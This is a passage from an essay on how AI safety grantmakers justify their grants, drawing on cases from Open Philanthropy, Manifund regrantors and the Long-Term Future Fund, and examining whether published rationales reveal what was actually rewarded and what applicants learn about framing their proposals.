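Four months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy funded Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of the most respected researchers in the field, who led the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA). *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) describes a grant of $2.4 million over four years, with $1.6 million for Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal and $800,000 for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. These were the amounts the professors said they could use productively.

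An outsider would probably guess that Open Philanthropy made the grant because of Bengio's reputation. Readers on LessWrong saw it that way, and in *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research* one of them called it really good news that somebody so credible in deep learning was leading the work.

Open Philanthropy justified this grant mainly as field-building, although it looks like an attempt to gain credibility. It argued that few potential grantees were better placed to build up a supply of safety researchers, because many of the most talented people in machine learning spent some time in Bengio's laboratory before moving on. That also gave it more confidence in the quality of the research. Next it cited the overlap between Bengio's views on safety and its own, and the likelihood that he would be a valuable member of the safety community and bring his laboratory along. Respectability appears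 only in the background to the grant, where Open Philanthropy hoped that such programmes could set a good example and "provide leadership for the broader machine learning community".

The stated risk was technical, in that some of Open Philanthropy's advisers had reservations about parts of Bengio's research plan. Staff were not especially concerned, since they expected researchers in a new field to disagree. They thought the grant would be worthwhile even if Bengio did exactly what he had proposed, and they left him free to change direction.

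The conditions for renewal in 2020 don't match the case for the grant very well. Open Philanthropy would probably renew if its advisers and others in the field thought the research was going well, and if it understood better why Bengio expected the work to help. It would probably stop if he spent half or more of the money on directions it found unpromising. It set no test for its main reason for the grant, such as the number of his students who went on to work on safety, which a university group could have supplied more easily than almost anyone.

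MILA, now called Mila, later received another $2 million over two years for AI safety research. Open Philanthropy's *Mila AI Safety Research* gives no reason for this grant beyond the focus area.

The most striking part of the outcome is Bengio's own career, which nobody could credibly have promised in 2017 as the result of a $2.4 million grant. He shared the 2018 Turing Award and, according to Longterm Wiki's *Yoshua Bengio*, has since worked increasingly on AI risks and governance. In 2023 he was among the first to sign the Statement on AI Risk, and he became one of the best-known people calling for more caution.

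But Open Philanthropy's grant may have had little to do with Bengio's change of mind. One of the LessWrong readers had met him at a conference three years earlier and found him rather dismissive of AI safety. The reader credited the change to a 2017 conference held by the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, before Open Philanthropy had given Bengio anything. The grant may have kept him in touch with safety researchers when he might have lost interest, or he might have reached the same views on his own once AI systems became more capable. The respectability claim succeeded about as well as such a claim can, but it is still impossible to say how much credit the funder deserves.

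### Informing people who decide

ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, received $37,000 from two of Manifund's regrantors, Joel Becker and Evan Hubinger, in 2023 and 2024. Its founder, Jordan Schneider, ran it part-time on $35,000 a year. He wanted to write more about AI in China and to hire a researcher to cover only that. He said he would measure success by audience size and influence on the wider discussion.

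Becker was a fan of the ChinaTalk podcast but could not tell what it was supposed to achieve. On the page for Manifund's *Support for deep coverage of China and AI*, he listed four possibilities: getting policymakers to take specific actions, improving the information available to everyone, developing Schneider's own expertise, and training new China specialists. He then asked for concrete policy wins, or near misses, that might not have happened without ChinaTalk. He added that there was very little pressure to answer, because somebody doing such broad work shouldn't waste time tracking its effects in detail.

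Schneider didn't feel comfortable answering many of these questions in public, so he and Becker talked privately. Becker came away reassured. He was impressed by a list of senior American officials whom Schneider had briefed over the past year, and had decided that the four goals reinforced one another, so he needn't choose between them. He still thought the grant looked too good to be true, so he consulted two people he trusted. Both were enthusiastic, including a China expert who had once been mildly sceptical of Schneider's technical knowledge. Becker called ChinaTalk perhaps the best opportunity on Manifund so far and offered $10,000. When he later added $5,000, he was less optimistic but still broadly agreed with his earlier assessment.

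Becker's enquiries were thorough for a grant of that size. He established that powerful people listened to Schneider, which is a claim about relationships, and that knowledgeable people respected him. Nothing Becker published shows that any official decided anything differently because of Schneider.

Richardson reported that ChinaTalk's subscribers had since grown from 26,000 to 51,000, and was particularly impressed that it covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before January 2025, when most of the West seemed to notice the company all at once. Richardson, a former trader, thought that advance knowledge might have been worth a lot of money, which is a good test of whether the information was worth having. By the time of Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, ChinaTalk had five full-time staff, and its funders included Coefficient Giving. ChinaTalk itself makes the strongest claim about its effect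 on policy, saying on its website that thousands of senior officials and business leaders rely on it for their decisions.

SaferAI, a French group, helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and took part in similar efforts by the OECD and the American standards agency NIST. It also publishes ratings of how well the leading developers manage risk. Adam Gleave gave it $100,000 in early 2025, about a quarter of his budget as a regrantor. In the reasons Manifund published, he wrote that SaferAI had quickly become a reputable source on AI risk management and had built connections with people in policy who could use its research. He had not searched widely for alternatives, and he claimed only that SaferAI was good enough to fund, not that it was the best project available.

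Gleave's main doubt was about management. SaferAI's leaders were inexperienced, and the organisation was growing fast while working on standards, ratings and policy advice. SaferAI acknowledged in its proposal that many of its staff were junior and that the senior ones had mostly gained their experience in neighbouring fields such as aviation standards. It planned to narrow its focus over the next six months. Richardson shared the worry, but based this only on what Gleave and SaferAI had written. Paying a salary to the director, Siméon Campos, who had been living on other grants, seemed a clearly good use of the money, more so than hiring more junior people.

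Neither of them publicly asked which sentence of which standard SaferAI had changed. Their doubts were about staffing and growth, which an outsider can judge from a list of employees. The proposal discussed the policy work more openly, warning that AI companies were lobbying against safety standards and that many of SaferAI's initiatives could fail even if it did everything well.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most explicit policy claim of the three when he gave Epoch AI $200,000 to try out a new benchmark, a standard set of problems for measuring what AI models can do. His explanation on Manifund began with Epoch's past work, the people on the project and his early conversations with them. He then argued that benchmarks that help forecast artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) are "very valuable for informing policymakers and catalyzing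 important policy efforts".

The need Aschenbrenner described was real enough. Open Philanthropy's call for research on testing AI models quoted the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which warned that companies were releasing models faster than anyone could evaluate the risks. But he did not say which policymakers he had in mind or what they would do with a better forecast.

Richardson worried that the benchmark would help developers build the capabilities it measured. Developers increasingly train models by giving them hard problems and rewarding correct answers, so they need many problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch had already made one such benchmark, FrontierMath, which OpenAI commissioned and could use, except for a part that Epoch held back. Richardson suspected that OpenAI had expected either faster progress or good publicity from it. The hard problems and reliable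 scoring that let officials trust a benchmark also make it useful for training. Richardson acknowledged that people disagree about whether faster progress is bad, but thought on balance that it makes a catastrophe more likely.

Outsiders could not settle the matter, because Epoch kept the design confidential to prevent anyone from copying it first. Manifund normally publishes the reasoning behind its regrants and recommends using other funders for grants unsuited to publication. Austin Chen approved this grant anyway. He would have preferred a fuller explanation, but he thought highly of Epoch and generally deferred to the regrantors. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists another $1 million in general support in the same month from two donors, including Jaan Tallinn.

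A regrantor who gave Epoch a token amount on another occasion considered its influence on policy in more detail. In a comment on the Manifund page for *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI*, the regrantor described Epoch's purpose as keeping officials, businesses and the safety community well informed, but was less sure that the information reached them. The evidence was scattered, such as Epoch's graphs appearing in a slide deck of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. The regrantor also asked whether good information might persuade more people to join a race to build powerful AI, but guessed that this no longer mattered much because most of them already knew that AI was important. The regrantor cautioned that policy was not their area of expertise.

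Even this much reasoning is hard to find for large policy grants. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended two grants totaling $2,995,207 to GovAI in February 2025, about 80 times what ChinaTalk got from Manifund. The funder's text, which Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* reproduces, has one sentence that could serve as a reason, which says that GovAI researches AI governance and helps build a community of people who do such research. A reader can guess at a policy reason and a field-building one, but not at which decisions the research should improve. In the same year, Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation, a large American policy institute, $2.5 million for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. The terms imply a good deal of trust in Matheny.

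### Influence that nobody can trace

Staff at Coefficient Giving may well have asked hard questions about GovAI in private. Zvi Mowshowitz has described what can happen when a funding panel doesn't ask them. In 2021 he was one of six recommenders in a Survival and Flourishing Fund round that distributed $9.6 million. Several applicants wanted to write papers on AI policy, and many of the papers relied on roughly the same argument, that safe AI costs more than unsafe AI, so developers face a prisoner's dilemma in which each is tempted to skip the precautions and all end up worse off. The proposed remedy was that somebody should do something, probably through regulation.

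Mowshowitz noticed that the panel tended to accept this story as a form of impact because it was familiar, and that it treated general claims to gain "influence" in much the same way. Counting both was conventional, but he could not see that either led to anything, and nobody had shown that they did.

Two circumstances made this easier. The panel had more money than projects it was excited about, so an applicant only had to look better than leaving the money unspent. The recommenders also had very little time, and a familiar story is quick to assess. Mowshowitz was a self-declared sceptic of the community that most applicants came from, and he warned that these were impressions he had not proved. Still, if the habit has lasted, it affects far more money, because the fund now directs far more. In 2025, more than half of what the fund recommended for AI was for organisations working on policy,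 strategy and communication.

He saw some merit in influence as a reason for funding. He thought one project, run from the Centre for Effective Altruism, had a solid case that it was getting real access for people who would use it well, but that the panel had given it too much money. He could also imagine a defence of the repetitive papers, on the grounds that officials might listen only after someone had written the same paper twenty times, each time in a tone suited to a different audience.

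A more general defence is that a funder who refused every claim it couldn't trace would fund hardly any policy work, because laws and company policies have many causes and the people who make them seldom say what convinced them. Such a funder would also leave the argument to the AI companies' lobbyists. Karnofsky made a similar point about philanthropy as a whole at an event in June 2017 (transcribed in Open Philanthropy, 2017). The Rockefeller Foundation paid for early research behind the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in poor countries, and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick paid for the development of the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky said that if anyone had asked the foundation to prove beforehand that its research would work, any proof it gave would have been wrong.

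These are good reasons to fund projects without proof in advance, but weaker reasons to give up on checking the results later, because everybody could see afterwards that the wheat grew and the pill worked. The wheat and the pill are also famous successes, and the equally hopeful projects that failed are mostly forgotten.

Evidence for only one step in a grant's path to impact can still be useful to a funder. Suppose that a $100,000 policy grant does good only if officials read the work, it persuades them, they change a decision, and the change helps. If these steps have chances of 50, 10, 10 and 50 per cent, the grant has a 0.25 per cent chance of working and breaks even if success is worth $40 million. If the funder confirms with a few phone calls that officials do read the work, the first chance rises to 100 per cent and the break-even value halves to $20 million, though the other steps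 are as doubtful as before.

Becker did roughly this with ChinaTalk. He could not trace a decision to it, so he checked the names of the officials and asked people who knew the field. The defence is strong here, because a rule against untraceable effects would have excluded a cheap grant with better evidence than most.

Effects on policy are sometimes hard to trace only because nobody has looked for them. SaferAI could have gone further by comparing its suggestions with the successive drafts of the European Union's code of practice, which were public. A match wouldn't prove that SaferAI was responsible, because other groups may have suggested the same thing, but many suggestions that no draft adopted would suggest that it had little influence.

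An easily recognised goal doesn't make a grant better. In October 2025 Ryan Kidd gave $10,000 towards a persuasion campaign for an AI treaty between the United States and China, according to Manifund's grant index. Everyone would notice such a treaty, but a campaign of that size must have a tiny chance of bringing one about, and we would learn little from its failure about whether the idea was worth trying. A funder who insisted on visible results might prefer projects like this to a newsletter that makes many officials slightly better informed.

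The OpenAI grant is the hardest case for the defence. Open Philanthropy had a seat on the board, a director who attended every week and a written list of questions, yet the public evidence is little more than a statement that influence on a board is hard to establish. If that is the best a funder can do with $30 million and inside access, many relationship claims will stay untestable however carefully anyone follows them up, and funders could reasonably pay less for them.

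By the same reasoning, a funder who accepts that a grant may inform officials in ways nobody can trace must accept that it may speed up AI development just as untraceably. OpenAI and the Epoch benchmark could plausibly have done both. Richardson and the regrantor who made the token donation to Epoch at least weighed the possible benefit against the possible harm. Aschenbrenner listed two reservations about the benchmark, neither of which concerned what might happen if it succeeded: the pilot might not work, and Epoch had other funding, though not for this project.

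## Whether a published reason shows what was rewarded

An applicant who reads Aschenbrenner's comment on the Epoch benchmark might notice the line about policymakers and add a similar one to her own proposal. She would be assuming that the comment shows why Epoch received its $200,000, and that the same rationale could get her funded. Her inference needs four premises.

1. The evaluator held the reason that the writeup gives.
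2. The reason moved the decision. Without it, the grant would have been smaller or would not have happened.
3. Applications that offer this kind of reason succeed more often than applications that don't.
4. What succeeded then will succeed now.

All four have to be true. A regrantor can sincerely believe that a benchmark will help officials and still fund it only because she admires the team. Or the promise of helping officials may decide this grant, while most other applicants who make the same promise are turned down.

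### Reasons the writer held

In the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2019 report, Oliver Habryka wrote that some of his grants probably had more publicly defensible arguments in their favour than the ones he gave. He said he had tried instead to explain what actually drove his decisions, and he apologised that some of it would be hard to follow. This is a good reason to believe him, as are the many doubts in his writeups that someone promoting the grants would have cut. It also means that a fund manager could have published a tidier but less accurate rationale without readers noticing.

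Helen Toner, another manager that year, separated her own opinions from the committee's. She justified a $60,000 grant to HIPE, which helps British civil servants have high-impact careers, by citing its progress with volunteers and the Cabinet Office's willingness to give its first employee a desk. She added that she personally saw promise in specialised career coaching, but that the managers had not mentioned this when they discussed the grant. Without that caveat, readers would have taken the coaching as a reason for the decision.

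The most enthusiastic manager usually wrote the explanation, so even a sincere one can mislead readers about why a grant was made. Suppose an application needs an average score above 2.5, and one manager gives it +5 for its research idea while two others give it +1. One of the two then notices that the project is cheap and raises her score to +2, which is enough to fund it. The price decided the outcome, but the enthusiast writes about the research idea. In 2019 any manager could also veto a grant, so every grant depended on the other managers' reasons for not objecting, which they seldom published.

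Writeups also leave out reasons when fund managers are short of time. Habryka explained in *Long-Term Future Fund* (2020) that the managers gave shorter explanations than usual for the November 2019 grants because they were busy with restructuring and fundraising after the round. For the August round, Ben Pace, a colleague at LessWrong, had helped him. They discussed the grants, each drafted some of the writeups, and revised the drafts until they matched Habryka's thinking. A colleague's questions can draw out reasons that a busy manager would have skipped, so the long writeups are probably more complete.

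Some reasons never appear in a writeup because they rule out grants before one is written. Caleb Parikh described legal and reputational limits of this kind in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Suppose he passed over a promising company because the grant would have burdened the host charity, and funded a student instead. In the writeup, he would praise the student and leave out the company, though the omission wouldn't make the praise false. Parikh was speaking only for himself, but he thought most of the fund's grants were comfortably within those limits.

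Manifund's regrantors have a different motive to slant their writeups, because other funders read them. The founder of Timaeus credited public comments with helping the group to raise more money. The funding platform grantmaking.ai, which started with a $1 million round run with Manifund, recruits reviewers by offering them this kind of influence. *We're building grantmaking.ai* invites experts to publish their opinions and "actually influence where money flows". A regrantor who wants others to fund the same project needs arguments that they can check. If she funded a researcher because of one brilliant conversation, she might write about the research plan instead.

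If regrantors did this often, their comments would play down personal impressions and focus on plans and effects. But trust in people was the main reason in nine of the 19 comments whose reasons were counted. Manifund also wants regrantors to rely on such trust, and wrote when announcing its 2025 regrantors that the investor's rule "Fund people, not projects" applies to regrants too. So the regrantors probably meant what they wrote, although some may have noticed that a well-known researcher's endorsement persuades donors better than an argument does.

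A few public comments give almost no reason for the grant. On Manifund, the team behind grantmaking.ai explained six of its 2026 grants, worth $223,000 in total, only by naming Gavin Leech as the person who had recommended them, with a link to its own site in five cases. Leech presumably had reasons for recommending them, but the comments don't state them.

### Dan Hendrycks's grant to his own organisation

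Dan Hendrycks had a stake in a project he funded and wrote about. As a regrantor, he gave $250,000 to AI Safety & Society, a planned website for articles on AI safety that would be faster than academic journals and more careful than social media. The Center for AI Safety, which he directs, was setting up the site, and the proposal listed him as one of three people on the team. The money would pay for writers, an editor, a project manager and marketing.

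On the page for Manifund's *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety*, Hendrycks gave three reasons for the grant: the field needed such a platform, the team had experience in journalism, and the Center had strong networks among academics who might contribute. He worried that it would be hard to keep producing good articles and that finding readers might take a lot of marketing. He explained the amount by saying he had reviewed a budget. Under conflicts of interest, he wrote, "I will be advising this project." This was true but left out that he ran the organisation, which readers had to learn from the proposal further up the page.

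Hendrycks very likely believed all three points, since people who start a project usually think the world needs it. The second premise is the problem, because he was already on the team when he wrote as a funder that the website was worth paying for. His comment therefore can't show that an argument persuaded him. An applicant who copied his three points into her proposal would be copying the reasons of someone who didn't need to be persuaded.

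Richardson considered the grant a poor fit for Manifund but a reasonable use of money. Donors who value Hendrycks's own projects can give to the Center directly. Regranting is meant for donors who value his ability to find and judge other people's work. Richardson would have been less keen on the programme if most regrantors had used their budgets as Hendrycks did.

Hendrycks thought the website, by then called AI Frontiers, was too new to serve as an example. He suggested his earlier grant for the WMDP benchmark instead, which he thought had similar characteristics and had had more time to show results. Time alone would not answer Richardson's objection, which was about who made the decision, not how the website would do. But Richardson conceded that a big success might make it matter less how a project was funded, and Hendrycks had a good case on results. In 2026 Manifund counted the $190,000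 WMDP grant among its greatest successes. The grant had paid consultants to write about 3,600 questions on dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons, and the set became the standard test for methods that make AI models forget such knowledge.

### Reasons that moved the decision

People can be sincere about their reasons and still be wrong. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) reviewed experiments in which people explained their own behaviour badly. In one, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

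Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran an experiment closer to grantmaking in the same year. They gave students a file on a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre and varied a few details, such as whether she had excellent grades or had spilled coffee at the interview. The students rated her and then estimated how much each detail had affected their ratings. The estimates had little to do with the real effects, except in ratings of her intelligence, but they closely matched the guesses of people who had not read the file. The students seem to have based their estimates on what would sensibly influence a person rather than on introspection. A fund manager could likewise attribute a grant to the research idea when a friend's enthusiasm had tipped the decision.

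The exception for intelligence gives fund managers some defence. The students may have been accurate because they were applying a familiar rule, that good grades are a sign of intelligence. A manager who follows a familiar rule, such as backing people whose last project worked, may report that accurately too. *Verbal Reports as Data* (K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, 1980) also argues that people describe their thinking much better during a task than afterwards. The Long-Term Future Fund later required an investigator's assessment before the vote, and those private assessments are probably the best evidence of what the investigators thought. The public explanations usually came afterwards, and the fund had already paid out most of the money when the August 2019 report appeared.

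Zvi Mowshowitz's account of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 round gives more specific grounds for doubt. The recommenders investigated only some of the applicants, usually with one person spending a few hours on each. For the rest, they relied largely on their existing impressions and earlier funders' decisions. Several applicants received six- or seven-figure grants with, in his view, remarkably little to support them. He also feared that he himself had turned down one applicant, for which his notes had not been saved, because of other people's vague impressions.

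A recommender's reason for supporting an organisation didn't fully determine how much money it got. Mowshowitz was excited about the Topos Institute, a group of mathematicians working on the problems they thought most important. He later regretted not giving it more, and blamed the software's default settings and the modest amount that Topos had asked for. By default, the software assumed that the value of each additional dollar fell in a straight line, reaching zero at the last dollar the applicant could use. Suppose a recommender's money runs out when the next dollar is worth half as much as the first. An organisation that could use $200,000 then gets $100,000. If it describes plans for $400,000 instead, it gets $200,000, although the recommender's reason for supporting it hasn't changed.

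Better evidence comes from cases where a funder changed its mind. One glowing review was the main new evidence behind Open Philanthropy's much larger second grant to MIRI. Staff had also become less worried about seeming to endorse MIRI, so the review's effect can't be isolated, but readers can see what changed. By contrast, Neel Nanda begins his Manifund comment on his $200,000 grant to Forethought by saying that he asked the group to apply. He must already have thought well of it, so the proposal's framing could not have caused his interest.

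A reason that persuades one evaluator may also fail to persuade another. For *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon sent 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already judged to new reviewers. They concluded that whether an applicant got a grant depended about half on the proposal and the scientist, and about half on the chance of who reviewed it. For *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 medical proposals and found no agreement about their quality. The reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

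All 25 of those proposals had won funding, some after revision, so the sample left out bad proposals, which reviewers might have agreed on. AI safety evaluators also talk to one another often, which should bring their scores closer together. Still, the contrast between Alex Zhu's writeups and Habryka's suggests that assessments at the Long-Term Future Fund similarly depended on who made them. An applicant who learned from Zhu's writeups to stress her ideas would have gained little if Habryka had assessed her application.

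### Reasons in applications that failed

Writeups describe winners, so they can't show how often a reason wins. Suppose a fund receives 100 applications and pays for 20.

| Application | Received | Funded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a field-building reason | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| Offers no field-building reason | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 20 | 20% |

Applicants who left out a field-building reason were more than twice as likely to succeed as those who offered one, even though 60 per cent of the winners offered one. The reason is common among winners only because it is even more common among unsuccessful applicants, so someone who read only the writeups would wrongly conclude that the fund likes field-building. A rare reason can also be a strong one. Credibility appears in only two of the Long-Term Future Fund's 32 writeups, but if only three applicants offered it, two of the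 three won.

The writeups also record the funder's reasons, which may differ from the applicant's. Joar Skalse, for instance, applied for a grant to fund training, but Habryka mainly wanted the research that might follow. Testing the third premise would require comparing what successful and unsuccessful applicants wrote.

The Long-Term Future Fund came closest to making this possible. In late 2023 it published ten invented grants, each modelled on one to three real applications that it had recently turned down for lack of money. The real applications were among the most promising it had refused. Half of the invented grants were for technical research on AI. In one, the applicant wanted $50,000 for nine months of work on what language models know and on detecting when they lie. The applicant had two workshop papers, one of which had come in the top three of a competition at a leading conference,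 and had done fairly well with an earlier grant from the fund. Earlier that year the fund had made its $167,480 lie-detection grant. The fund could have given a direct technical reason for supporting either project, so that reason can't explain why it supported one and not the other.

Praise for the applicant doesn't explain it either. Trust in people appears in 28 of the 32 writeups, but all ten near misses also describe the applicant's background, mostly in flattering terms. Policy reasons may be rare among winners partly because applications that give them often fail. Only two of the fund's 11 AI writeups from 2022–23 mention policy, while three of the nine near misses that concerned AI promised to influence governments or companies: one through policy work and lobbying in Washington, one through a report urging investors to press technology firms on safety, and one by paying an immigration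 lawyer so that a British researcher could work for the American government. The numbers are too small to settle this, though, and the managers who invented the near misses may have chosen them for variety.

The Long-Term Future Fund later published *The grant decision boundary*, a list of nine fictionalised grants that it had narrowly accepted or rejected. The fund did not reveal which were which. The list includes $6,000 for a programmer to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable code, $50,000 to build an AI safety community in Southeast Asia, and $175,000 for three years of doctoral work on predicting how AI systems behave. All nine come with a sensible purpose and an impressive record. One reader wrote that they really missed knowing the verdicts.

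Reasons could matter much more than these lists suggest. The managers picked applications close to the funding line, where funded and rejected applications are bound to look alike. If most rejected applications give no coherent reason why the work would help, then giving one could greatly improve an applicant's chances of getting near the line. Nobody outside the fund can check this, because neither list includes ordinary rejections.

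Individual rejections occasionally become public. Open Philanthropy turned down the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, in a letter that the group later released. Open Philanthropy praised the group's thinking on policy but doubted its political skills and its lobbying record. It added that money for lobbying organisations was especially scarce, partly because American tax law treats donations to them less favourably. So it accepted part of the policy case and refused because of the group's people and its legal status as a lobbying organisation. But this is only one letter, and an evaluator may soften a refusal just as she may polish a writeup. The Long-Term Future Fund sent the same group a standard rejection, explaining that it had too many applications to give feedback.

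Manifund's unfunded proposals are the best source, because outsiders can read what the applicants wrote. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's proposal to study "constructability" as a safer approach to machine learning offers a direct technical reason, but one Manifund page lists it with $0 raised. Perhaps no regrantor ever saw it, whereas Nanda had already decided to look at Forethought. A simple comparison of funded and unfunded proposals would mostly measure which applicants know a regrantor.

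A fair comparison would take all the proposals posted in the same few months, except those a regrantor had asked for, and have readers who didn't know the outcomes sort the applicants' reasons. Nobody seems to have done this, although the proposals are public. A reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's list of near misses suggested something similar for that fund, a contest to predict which applications succeed. Even if the reasons predicted success, they might not have contributed to it. If the most capable researchers tend to offer technical reasons, technical reasons will predict success even if funders look only at ability.

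### Old reasons and new money

According to Mowshowitz, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's panel had so much money in 2021 that any one of its recommenders, if put in charge of all of it, would have returned a substantial part. The software let recommenders save money for later rounds by assigning it to an imaginary applicant called "hold". By 2024 Mowshowitz was rating talent funnels lower, partly because money was short.

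A change in how much money is available can change whether a reason wins a grant. Suppose a recommender values ten projects at 1 to 10 points, and values unspent money at 3. In a year with plenty of money, she funds the seven projects above 3. In a year with money for only two projects, she funds those at 9 and 10. If a familiar argument about gaining influence raises a project from 2 points to 5, the project gets a grant only in the first year. Anyone who concluded from that year's grants that such arguments succeed would be badly prepared for the second.

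Asya Bergal, then chair of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), reported a similar change there. The managers raised their bar at the end of 2022, and 28 per cent of the grants they had made earlier that year would have fallen short of the new one. Under that bar, those applicants would have been rejected with the same plans and the same reasons. By August 2023 the pass mark was 2.9, up from between 2.0 and 2.5. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* uses invented projects to show donors how the bar would fall as donations rose. With only $100,000 for six months, the fund might still have spent $40,000 on a senior contractor at a leading research institution.

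Money may now become plentiful again. Manifund wrote in 2026 that everyone expected a lot of money from Anthropic and OpenAI to reach AI safety soon, and that good opportunities were lacking. Parikh wrote that other funders were interested in how to spend billions from AI company employees. If they are right, the results of 2021 may be a better guide to the next few years than those of 2024. But Mowshowitz traced the 2021 surplus mainly to cryptocurrency fortunes, and it didn't last.

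Evaluators' tastes seem to have changed less than their budgets. Trust in people appears in 90 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 writeups and 82 per cent of those from 2022–23. Field-building went from 48 to 45 per cent, and direct technical reasons from 38 to 45 per cent. The later group has only 11 writeups, so one writeup shifts a figure by nine points, which is more than any of these differences. Although the fund is closing, two of its evaluators, Habryka and Parikh, planned to take part in the first round of Lightcone Commons, and the reasons that persuaded them in 2022 may well persuade them again.

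### What became of the early grants

Funders might also change what they reward because they learn which of their reasons were right. In 2021, when recipients of the Long-Term Future Fund's November 2018 and April 2019 grants had had at least two years to produce something, Sempere checked how the grants had turned out, and was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done so. Sempere excluded five grants worth $195,000 because of a possible conflict of interest. For the other recipients, Sempere ran quick searches on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, aiming for most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time.

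| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere summed this up as a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent, which seems too low given the table. Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, did at least as well as expected, and they account for 41 per cent of the money. The six grants with unknown outcomes averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the rest, so if all six succeeded, the successful share of the money would rise to 76 per cent. Sempere at first suspected that grants with no visible results had failed, but follow-up enquiries showed that some recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

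Sempere found the rate disappointing at first, then thought it might show that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. Someone else's first reaction was that so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk. Both readings are possible because the table counts grants without measuring how much good each one did, and a single exceptional result could outweigh all the others.

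Success meant roughly that a project had achieved the purpose given in the writeup, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. The two evaluations that Sempere made public show that this standard falls well short of testing the published reasons. In one, Sempere judged that Robert Miles's videos had done better than expected because they now averaged about 107,000 views. Habryka had funded them to bring researchers into the field, and Sempere acknowledged that nobody could yet tell whether they did.

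Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow, received $50,000 and did as well as expected. Habryka had backed it as the only promising project he knew of in Russia that helped people work on catastrophic risks and clear thinking. By its organiser's account, the grant kept it alive until it became financially independent in 2020, and its online events now drew 100 to 120 registrations a week. Sempere judged that the case for its impact was about the same as three years earlier, so the centre's survival added little evidence for the reason behind the grant.

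Sempere also found some of the published reasoning opaque, and thought the managers sometimes had information they chose not to publish. One kind of reason did predict success, as recipients who had already done the sort of work they applied to do did significantly better. That supports the managers' habit of trusting people with a record, at least when the record is in the same line of work. It doesn't support trust based on private impressions. A fund that followed the finding strictly would also favour people who can afford to work unpaid first.

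The evaluation covers only people who received money. If rejected applicants did equally well elsewhere, the managers' reasons did not identify stronger applicants. Manifund's 2026 list of six successes, which its staff chose from past regrants ranked by the AI system Claude, has the same gap. The list can show that regranting sometimes succeeds, but not how often or which reasons predicted success.

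Sempere kept the full grant-by-grant version private because public verdicts might be wrong and could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed. Some of the fund's managers saw it and found it at least somewhat useful. They could compare their old reasons with the results, but applicants had only the original writeups.

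## What applicants can learn about framing

Few evaluators have told applicants plainly what gets an organisation funded. Zvi Mowshowitz did so after his first round as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, in 2021. He listed ten things that would bring an organisation more money, and stressed that they were not the things he wanted organisations to do. He published the list because secrecy favours insiders, who can learn the rules from friends, but he worried that some readers would use the details to fake whatever evaluators were looking for.

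His first piece of advice was simply to apply, since applying took little effort and the average grant was large. He knew of a group that applied with almost no hope and got nothing, but he still thought it had been worth trying. His other nine pieces of advice fall into three groups.

- *Framing*: ask for a lot of money, make a credible case that you could spend it, and tell a legible story of impact that fits a cause the evaluators already recognise.
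- *Standing*: seem competent, seem committed to the right causes, and associate with insiders, though not so closely that friendly recommenders have to stand aside.
- *Avoidance*: stay away from obvious potential harms and from associations that make people uncomfortable, and don't get caught lying.

Recommenders mostly used standing and avoidance as filters. One vague remark about an organisation's competence could do it a lot of damage. Recommenders sometimes backed a cheap project because it seemed unlikely to do harm, even if it might not do much good. Insiders had an easier time because busy recommenders already knew them or knew someone who did. But connections could also hurt an applicant. Zvi had to recuse himself from Lightcone Infrastructure's application and thought this had cost it a decent amount of money.

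Applicants can do little about their standing in the week before a deadline. Framing is the easiest part of an application to change, so published advice is most likely to affect how applicants frame their work.

### The same evaluator three years later

When Zvi served again in 2024, many applications fitted his description. Applicants asked for far more than their organisation had ever spent, and told a tidy story that linked the organisation to credible people and mentioned no serious downside. He didn't regret publishing the list, but he went through his ratings again to correct for it. He checked whether each request was reasonable for that organisation and tried to reward modest ones. He also considered whether applicants wanted full or partial funding, for how long, and whether they planned to grow faster than is usually wise. He guessed that asking for more still helped on average,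 but less than before, and he was sure it had backfired with at least one recommender.

A tidy story is weaker evidence of a strong applicant once everybody knows to tell one. Suppose that half of 100 applicants are strong. At first, 40 strong applicants and 10 weak ones tell a tidy story, so an applicant who tells one has an 80 per cent chance of being strong. After the advice to tell one spreads, 45 strong and 35 weak applicants do so, and the chance falls to 56 per cent, only slightly better than the 50 per cent chance for an applicant picked at random.

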